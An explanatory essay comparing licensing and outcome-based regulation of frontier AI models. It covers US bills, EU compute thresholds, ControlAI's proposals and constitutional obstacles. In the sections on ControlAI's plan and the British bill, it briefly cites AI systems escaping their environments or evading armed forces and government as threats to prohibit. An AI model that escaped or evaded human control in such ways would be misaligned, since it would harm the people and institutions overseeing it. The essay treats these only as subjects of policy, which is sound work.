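# Outcome-Based Rules or Licensing for Frontier AI

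## The two approaches and how the dispute arose

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the newest models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, legislators, companies and researchers have disagreed about how governments should control the risks of these models. The two main kinds of proposal are licensing and outcome-based rules. Under licensing, a developer would need a public authority's permission before releasing a new frontier model, and perhaps before training one. An outcome-based rule states the result to achieve or the harm to avoid and lets the developer decide how. Supporters of outcome-based rules would mostly rely on courts and existing regulators to enforce them.

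### One model under each approach

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to offer to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times. The model is general-purpose, and Anthropic explains that its skill with flaws is a direct result of its general ability to understand and modify complex software. The same skill can be used to repair programs or break into them. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner organisations and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they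 could repair flaws first. The company made this decision itself, and it warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people less committed to safety.

Suppose a second developer wants to sell an equally capable model to everyone. Some months after its release, a criminal gang uses it to shut down a chain of hospitals.

Under licensing, the developer must first apply for a licence and give the authority the results of its pre-release tests, which evaluate the model's abilities or behaviour. The authority may approve the release, refuse it, or attach a condition, such as limiting the full version to vetted security professionals. After the attack, the developer files an incident report, which notifies the authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. If the developer broke the terms of its licence, the authority can withdraw the licence, which takes the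 model off the market.

Under outcome-based rules, the developer needs nobody's permission. It still has a reason to test, because the law can impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. After the attack, the hospitals or a state's attorney general sue for damages, and the outcome depends on whether the developer could have foreseen this misuse and did enough to prevent it. The hospitals may have to answer for their own defences to a sector regulator, an authority responsible for one field, such as medicines, cars or banking.

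The example shows a problem with both approaches. A licensing authority that takes three months to decide also keeps the model from the hospitals' own security staff, who could have used it to find vulnerabilities. A court can award money for a ruined network, but only after patients have gone without treatment. The prospect of a lawsuit restrains a developer only if it expects to be identified and sued, and to be able to pay.

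Management-based rules belong to neither family, and legislators have come to like them. They require a firm to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling a risk. The developer in the example would have to set out how it tests for hacking ability and what it will do if it finds any. The weakness is that the firm sets its own standard. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would therefore have the government test models and inspect safety practices, to confirm both that a developer follows its plan and that the plan is adequate. The second check can turn the rule into a licence, if an official must find the plan adequate before the developer may release anything.

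### Three separate choices

The dispute over licensing and outcome-based rules involves three choices that a legislature can make independently: when a rule applies, what it applies to, and what it prescribes. People often describe the two approaches as opposite ends of one scale, from strict to light, which is misleading because it treats these choices as one.

The most discussed difference between the two approaches is timing. Before-the-fact rules apply before release, and after-the-fact rules apply once harm or a breach has occurred. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gives three reasons for acting early. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning. Developers find it hard to stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. Models also spread.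 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted it on several websites, against Meta's terms. The last reason seems the strongest, since no authority can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. However, the white paper says that only the highest-risk activities would warrant licences, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It also says that licences for the models of 2023 could have been an excessive burden.

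The second choice is what the rule targets. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, distinguish rules for models, rules for uses and rules for companies. A rule for models needs a criterion for which models it covers. The usual candidate is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A rule for uses covers what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants. A rule for companies might apply once a firm spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, whatever models it builds. Critics of licensing tend to prefer rules for uses because they think these leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that such rules are lighter in practice. They argue that use-based regimes, such as the European Union's AI Act and several American state bills, can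 be more burdensome than rules for models, partly because the cost of compliance deters customers from adopting AI.

Rules also differ in what they prescribe. A rule can dictate a method (such as a particular test or safeguard), demand a plan, or set a result. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the American airwaves, defends rules that set results in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). He notes that a building code can require a house to withstand an earthquake without telling the builder how to drive a nail. His favourite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy. Because it gave off a weak radio signal, the commission required it to meet limits on interference but left the manufacturer to decide how.

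The Elmo case also fits neither approach neatly. The standard was about effects, as in outcome-based rules, but it came with a certification that electronic products need before they go on sale. The American Food and Drug Administration is the kind of sector regulator that opponents of AI licensing would like to rely on, yet the maker of a new drug or high-risk medical device may not sell it until the agency has approved it. Anderljung and colleagues list air travel, power generation and banking as other industries in which a firm needs the government's permission to operate. Leaving AI to existing regulators therefore determines who enforces the rules but not whether they act before or after harm occurs, and in some sectors it means requiring a licence.

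The same mistake appears in arguments for outcome-based rules. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) reasonably objects to one-time certification because no examiner can predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when it was examined. It proposes governing AI as societies govern driving, medical practice and critical infrastructure, with "baseline qualifications" followed by outcome-based rules on harm, responsibility and duty of care. But drivers and doctors need licences, so the analogy supports requiring a licence at the start and imposing liability afterwards. That is a respectable position, but hardly an alternative to licensing.

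### From the Senate hearing of 2023 to release review in 2026

A U.S. Senate subcommittee heard proposals for both approaches on 16 May 2023, when it questioned three witnesses about AI. According to the transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who spoke next, asked Congress for "precision regulation" of specific uses rather than the technology itself. Her plan would also have placed some duties on companies before any harm occurred, requiring them to assess the impact of higher-risk uses and attest that they had done so.

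That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the licensing idea into a one-page framework for legislation. According to Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition, and people harmed by AI could also sue the companies. The best-known licensing proposal in Congress thus covered both models and uses, and it included the liability that critics of licensing propose as the alternative.

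The first big legislative fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener that did not require a licence or other official approval to release a model. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and, after an amendment, cost at least $100 million in computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the final bill as having two main parts. Developers would have had to submit safety plans showing how they would test for and reduce the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had a duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the attorney general could have sought damages if a breach of that duty caused one. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that firms would also have had to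 be able to switch off the models under their direct control. SB 1047 therefore combined a management-based rule before release with an outcome-based rule after harm, and aimed both at models.

According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill on the grounds that it might slow innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. The bill OpenAI opposed was milder than the licences its chief executive had suggested sixteen months earlier.

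Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The veto was not a verdict on regulation before release, though people still cite it as one. His first objection, given to the state senate in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so, and that the public would have "a false sense of security". Later models support this objection. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model, could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell outside the bill.

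Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored whether people used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This objection is less convincing because the bill's duties concerned mass casualties and half a billion dollars in damage, which basic functions do not cause. A general-purpose model also has no single setting, since the same copy of Mythos Preview could tidy a spreadsheet and find a way into a power company's network. A rule that depended only on the setting would cover the power company and perhaps the attacker, but might never cover the developer.

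Newsom's third objection was that SB 1047 did not rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. His objections were chiefly to what the bill applied to, and hardly at all to its acting before harm occurred. In the same message, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and asked for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors.

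Wiener called the veto a "missed opportunity" in a statement on the California State Senate website and promised to work with the governor's AI safety working group the next year. In September 2025 Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December.

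Review before release returned in 2026 under a federal government that had campaigned against AI regulation. President Donald Trump signed an order for voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Ten days later, in June, the administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). By the end of the month, officials had revised their licence requirements and let selected organisations use Mythos again, CNN's *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* (2026) reported. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that the newest models from both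 OpenAI and Anthropic had received the government's go-ahead before wide release. This is called de facto licensing, in which developers need government approval in practice although no law requires it.

The US government's public position hardly changed. At a G20 meeting in September, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged other countries to avoid new AI rules and focus on outcomes, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang urges G20 nations to avoid AI rules* (The News International, 2026). In October, the White House and leading AI companies published voluntary commitments, which Londono (2026) welcomed in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation.

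Advocates of relying on existing law and voluntary standards often call their position "pragmatic" or "innovation-first", though supporters of licensing would not accept that their own view is impractical. Walker (2026) called Google's plan "pragmatic" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. The plan would adapt existing laws for everyday applications, but for frontier models it proposes a separate body, with industry backing and federal oversight, to set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. That part of the plan applies rules to models rather than uses, but does not make them compulsory. People outside Google's camp also use the word "pragmatic". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for AI risks to be handled in a "realistic, pragmatic manner", as Lawfare noted in a review of his proposals.

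## How a licence for frontier models would work

No American statute requires a licence for a frontier model, so proposals are the best guide to how one would work. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues contains the most detailed early design. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework outlines a similar idea in one page, and the campaign group ControlAI has published a much stricter plan. The three proposals differ most over what a company would need permission to do.

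### What the licence would permit

The narrowest version is a release licence. A company could train any model it liked but would need approval before releasing a new one widely, much as a drug maker does before selling a medicine. Under the white paper's design, the authority would grant the licence and keep it in force as long as the developer met a set of safety standards.

Anderljung and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers also use new models internally and try them on small groups, and some models may never go on sale. They therefore consider adding a development licence. To get one, a company might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keeps a register of risks and incidents, and assesses the risks of a training run before starting it. American law already controls some dangerous research in this way.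 Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before test flights, and most people who possess certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and submit to inspections.

A licence can also cover the company as a whole. Under the framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal, a developer would qualify by maintaining programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit the developer before granting the licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), likewise want rules to focus on a developer's procedures and activities. A company licence could spare developers from waiting for approval of every new model. However, the authority would learn little about any particular model, and frontier models can surprise even the people who build them. The framework was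 also vague about its scope. The Center for AI Policy, which supported it, said the eventual bill would need specific criteria for which systems require a licence.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10^25 operations. Cloud companies and data centres would need another if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second, and they would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need a third, though approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable.

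The licence for data centres is the most useful addition because it gives the regulator a source of information other than the developer. It would also cover many facilities too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, since a data centre at the threshold would have to run continuously for about three years to perform 10^25 operations.

### From application to appeal

Suppose a developer wants to release a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. To get a licence under the white paper's design, the developer would submit evidence on which dangerous abilities the model has or could acquire, and on how reliably it does what its developer and users intend. The assessment would count only the risk the model adds, so a model that repeats weapon instructions that are already easy to find is less of a concern than one that supplies a missing step. Outside experts would also examine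 the model, and Anderljung and colleagues want them to have enough time and access to do it properly, since a shallow audit can give false assurance.

The results would determine the terms of release. A model that is very unlikely to pose severe risks would need no special restrictions. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could release the model under careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and keep its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) away from high-risk parties. Some models are valuable in certain uses and dangerous in others, such as the white paper's example of an assistant that can help create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine immunity. The hacking model probably belongs in the same group. Its developer might have to check customers' identities, restrict further training by customers and prohibit certain applications.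 If no safeguard could reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, the developer should keep the model off the market and consider deleting it.

These categories are sensible, but an official would need to know where one ends and the next begins. In 2023 the white paper described methods for testing for dangerous abilities as at an early stage and too dependent on the tester's judgement. A licensing decision based on such tests would also depend on the official's judgement.

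The developer would still have obligations after approval, because users discover abilities that testers missed and better tools can make an unchanged model more capable. The white paper suggests that developers repeat a lighter risk assessment regularly, for example every three months, and before any large update. They should also be able to withdraw a model at short notice. A developer that has published the weights cannot do this, so Anderljung and colleagues would postpone open release of a frontier model until it appears safe enough.

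If a developer broke the rules, the authority could publicise the breach, impose fines or, in the worst cases, revoke the licence. The white paper's example of such a case is a company that ignores the regulator's explicit instructions and repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals do billions of dollars of damage. ControlAI would allow drastic action much sooner. Once a developer produced a prohibited capability, the regulator could cancel its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

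Appeals are the least covered part of the proposals. Neither the Blumenthal-Hawley framework nor ControlAI's plan mentions them, although a developer wrongly refused a licence could lose its lead over competitors within months. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) expect few problems with the constitutional right to a fair procedure, but they advise the government to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Without this definition, a developer would not know when it could demand a hearing.

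Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with a bill that would make testing compulsory. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would report the risks it found to the developer, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to refuse a release because of bad results. The bill also does not specify whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model. If the department required developers to wait, slow testing could have the same effect as a refusal.

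The bill would give the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. It seems better to collect evidence before setting the standards than to create the licence first, as the 2023 framework would have done.

### Licences and outright bans

ControlAI's plan also includes prohibitions that no licence could lift. It would prohibit AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments, or improving or developing other AI systems. It would also prohibit developers from building a system without a safety case, a documented argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. Read literally, the ban on AI improving AI would stop a developer from using one model to write the training code for the next.

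The group's later campaign relies on criminal law. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the British Parliament in September 2026. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overcome or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly worked towards such a system could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Intentionally automating AI research would also be a crime.

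The bill has little chance of becoming law. Bills from individual members rarely succeed (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*), and the government has declined to support this one. However, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is considering narrower measures on national security.

In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American version. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, it would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The pause is stricter than a licence in that a licence applicant can end the wait by producing good evidence, whereas a developer under the pause would have to wait for the regulator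 to finish the rules.

### Registration and private regulators

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who contributed to the 2023 white paper, proposes two lighter arrangements. Because governments know little about frontier models beyond what companies choose to disclose, she would require developers to register their most advanced models before offering them in a country. Developers would report the amount of computation and data used in training, the sources of the data, the number of parameters, the tests they ran, and what they know about the model's abilities and risks. The government would keep this information confidential, and the model would not have to pass any test.

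The registry would be enforced through customers. Businesses could buy only registered models, just as employers must check that a new worker has permission to work. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not looked for, the government could suspend registrations and quickly halt lawful sales, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch". Suspension would not stop a criminal with a downloaded copy. It is also a large power to attach to a filing requirement. Registration might become de facto licensing if officials could suspend a model whenever they thought a risk was serious enough, without a standard that the developer could meet.

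Her other proposal, developed with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, would license private regulators instead of developers. The government would set an outcome, for example that a model must not raise the risk of terrorists building a biological weapon above the level that exists without AI. Several competing private regulators would write the technical rules and test the models, and every developer would have to hire one and satisfy it. A regulator whose methods did not achieve the outcome could lose its licence. Hadfield hopes that competition will attract the investment and talent that testing needs and that governments struggle to provide.

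FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is a partial precedent, though it has no competitors.

Developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield answers that a lenient regulator risks losing its licence, and with it its whole business. This is convincing where the government can observe failures. It can compare the accident rate of self-driving cars, one of her examples, with that of human drivers. Biological attacks are different, since a single one would be a disaster and several years without one would prove very little. For the worst risks, officials would have to judge the quality of the tests directly, and the scheme exists largely because they find that difficult.

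### Reasons for requiring permission in advance

The main argument for a licence is that some harms, such as those of a pandemic, are irreversible, and compensation would not undo them. Opponents can reply that people learn what a model does partly by releasing it. Anderljung and colleagues themselves quote Dario Amodei, who said that a company has to deploy a model "to a million people before you discover" some of its abilities. An authority that holds a model back therefore also delays some of the evidence about it. This is a good reason to release a model in stages, which a licence could require, but a weaker reason to release it to everyone at once, because one of the million users might cause a disaster.

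Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. This is a stronger reason to require a licence for publishing weights than to require one for every release, because many leading models run only on their developers' servers, and the developers can withdraw them.

Refusing a licence would mostly delay the spread of an ability. Anderljung and colleagues found that competitors commonly reproduce or improve on new results within one to two years. Only about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, for example, Google DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. The delay is most useful if defenders can use the model in the meantime.

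Both supporters and sceptics of licensing cite the fact that developers know more than regulators. Supporters argue that a company should therefore have to produce evidence before release, while it still wants the government's approval. Sceptics question whether anyone should trust approval from an official who understands the model less well than the applicant. They would rather make the developer liable, so that the party that knows most about the risk pays for any harm.

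The white paper acknowledges the shortage of expertise and warns that regulators could come to depend on the industry for information. It suggests independent experts, staff rotation and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies. These measures would help against undue influence, but they would not by themselves give an agency people who can evaluate a frontier model, and the sceptics are right if it lacks such people.

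Competition is another reason to require licences. A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. Requiring every developer to have a licence would remove that disadvantage. However, a national licence binds only companies that the government can reach. Anderljung and colleagues would apply the rules to any model that people in the country can use, because companies want access to those customers. This should work for a foreign company that sells subscriptions in the United States, but it would do little about one that publishes its model's weights for free.

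Licensing could also reduce competition. The white paper acknowledges that licensing might concentrate power in the companies that hold licences, and recommends subsidies to help smaller developers comply and action against abuses of market dominance. It also warns that narrow political interests or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to approve models.

### China's approval system

China already has an approval system for chatbots. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of publicly available services that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. According to Hadfield, a 2024 draft of the security standard for licensing models required a model to answer a set percentage of questions from a standard question bank "correctly". Officials can compare the resulting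 score with a pass mark, but the American proposals still lack such a score.

The Chinese system has not prevented progress, since Hadfield counts DeepSeek among the increasingly powerful openly released models. But it illustrates the white paper's warning about political abuse. Mark and Scher cite DeepSeek's R1 model as an example of true censorship, because users who bring up the Tiananmen Square protests get a request to change the subject.

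The system is therefore evidence that a government can require approval and still have a strong AI industry, but it is much weaker evidence that approval prevents catastrophes, because a question bank tests only what a chatbot tells the public. A model could give every approved answer and still be able to break into a power company's network, and an examiner would discover this only by having the model attack realistic software.

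### Legal obstacles in the United States

An American licensing system would almost certainly need a new Act of Congress. Mark and Scher, who support approval rules, explain that under the major questions doctrine an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), ruling that the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorise a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), it also ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

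No existing agency has clear authority over frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce them. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, and no one challenged it in court before his successor revoked it. Mark and Scher still consider that law too risky a basis for licensing, because Congress wrote it to secure scarce supplies for national defence, and model weights are not scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them. The government's 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models relied on export controls, a separate power.

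Even with a statute, an agency would need to write detailed rules and keep them up to date. Under the ordinary procedure, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposal, the public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. These steps can take up to eight months, or about a year if a complex rule needs 180 days of comment, not counting the time for drafting and answering comments. A test designed for one generation of models might take effect when the next is already on sale. Congress could shorten the process by exempting the agency from some of these steps, but rules that only a few companies and officials understand would then get less outside scrutiny.

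The First Amendment is a less predictable obstacle. It makes courts suspicious of prior restraints, which are government restrictions on speech before it takes place, but whether a model counts as speech is unsettled. In Bernstein v. Department of State, a 1990s case about an encryption program that does not bind other courts, judges protected source code that people read and discuss, but not code that only instructs a machine. By analogy, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms and the text that people create with a model, but not the weights. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

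If the First Amendment applies, the government can ban a publication outright only by showing that it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Courts can uphold a licensing system on a weaker showing, provided that it has clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and that the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

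The last condition conflicts with the usual idea of a safety licence. Under ControlAI's plan, a developer that cannot make a safety case may not release its model, so the developer bears the burden of uncertainty. The constitutional safeguards, if they applied in full, would shift that burden to the government. The need for prompt decisions could also cut short the testing that makes a licence useful. The safeguards are not required for a content-neutral rule that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech. But a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on the content of the model's text, so a court might require the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

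Mark and Scher believe that a licence could meet this demand. They rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government prohibit a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that the organisations were planning an imminent attack on the United States, so they infer that a risk of future harm can be enough. They think the argument would work better for biological weapons than for loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract. Even for weapons, the comparison is imperfect because Holder concerned help for named terrorist groups, while a public release is mostly for people who mean no harm. A licence that kept one dangerous ability from unvetted users would be easier to defend in court than one that kept the whole model from everybody.

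## Which models or companies would be covered

Any rule for frontier AI must define whom it covers. Legislators can base the definition on how much computation went into training a model, what the model can do, what people use it for, or how large its developer is. A poor definition weakens both licensing and liability, because officials spend time on harmless models or the rule doesn't cover the developer of a dangerous one.

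### Counting operations

For most language models, one line gives a good estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to change each weight takes about four more. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so the formula includes only the active parameters.

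Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^25, operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 but far below the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above all three thresholds.

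Guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, call this the architecture-based approach. They also allow a hardware-based estimate from the chips a developer used. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example of each. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula. Another model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which the guidelines convert to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The second figure implies that the chips ran at about half their top speed, a share that an auditor with only the chip records would have to guess.

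Even so, developers can estimate compute before training starts, which is a big practical advantage. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, defends compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to the first phase of training, at which point there is no model to test.

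### The lines in current law

The EU has two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. The provider can contest the presumption but has to show that its model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of parameters and the size of its data set. Article 51 has no revenue test, so the same threshold applies to companies of any size.

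*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that has trained one is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, while smaller ones have lighter reporting duties.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same two thresholds. The original version also required more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but lawmakers dropped that test. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. It takes effect on 1 January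 2027.

So the smaller of the two models above would subject its developer to stricter duties only in Europe. The larger one falls under all three laws, but a developer with $100 million in revenue would be exempt from the stricter duties in both states.

These numbers have to be kept current. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The July text still uses 10^25. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and deliver its first report by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations. Lawmakers removed a provision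 that would have let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

### Why compute tracks risk less well than in 2023

The compute thresholds of 2023 relied on scaling laws, the pattern that a model's errors in predicting text fell by a roughly predictable amount as developers added computing power and data. The model's practical abilities usually improved too. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that this pattern might be ending. Companies were running short of good data for pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text, and were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs. Progress was coming from other methods, so Caputo expected many more companies to reach the frontier.

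Bertuzzi found tens of models approaching the EU's compute threshold, so developers are still doing large training runs. Caputo's more lasting point is that two models trained with the same amount of compute can now differ greatly in ability.

One reason is that OpenAI's o1 and later models reason through a problem at run time, before answering, and do better with more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite an OpenAI researcher, Noam Brown, who compared the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. The EU counts only computation done before deployment, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*. A model's legal status is therefore the same whether a customer pays for ten seconds of thinking or ten hours, even though ten hours makes it a much stronger tool. A developer can also run dozens of small models in parallel, each below the threshold.

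The laws do count reinforcement learning, which raises a different problem. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that refinement after pretraining once took about 1 per cent of the training budget, and that by mid-2025 observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations. If later training is 1 per cent of the total, the total is 9.1 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. If it is 20 per cent, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered.

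Whether a model is covered can then depend on how its developer counts the computing used to train it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include a failed training run that had to be restarted, or the computing used to generate synthetic training data. The EU's recital includes synthetic data generation, whereas SB 53's definition does not mention it. A developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower figure.

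Distillation weakens compute thresholds most, because a small model trained on a large one's outputs can acquire much of its skill. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^23 operations, about a fortieth of the EU's threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists distillation, fine-tuning and the expansion of existing models among the ways around compute thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines close part of the gap by adding the larger model's compute to the smaller model's total (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). California and New York add only the compute from the developer's "material modifications" to an earlier model, and a new network trained on another model's outputs is arguably not a modification.

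High-compute models are still worth examining, but low compute is no longer a good reason to assume that a model is safe.

### Measuring capability directly

An alternative is to cover any model that can do something dangerous, such as plan a biological attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that researchers still disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. Such abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. Worse, the rule would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would subject them to regulation.

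That last objection is serious if the rule depends on the developer's own tests, but weaker if a public body can act on outside evidence, as the Commission can after an alert from its scientific panel. A model's risk also depends on factors beyond its capability, as Cohere, a company that builds language models, argues in its policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds*. For example, a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous when only vetted security staff can use it.

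### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements by regulating companies. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because bad management can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas it makes sense to regulate each drug because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

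Some risks have little to do with any particular model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. It might use a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. A rule that applies to companies rather than models could cover all of these. It would also avoid the question of how much a developer can change a model before it counts as a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on everything it runs.

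A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be obvious. A company could still dispute which projects count toward the total, because their definition covers research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of roughly human-level ability across many fields. Even so, officials have more experience checking accounts than training runs.

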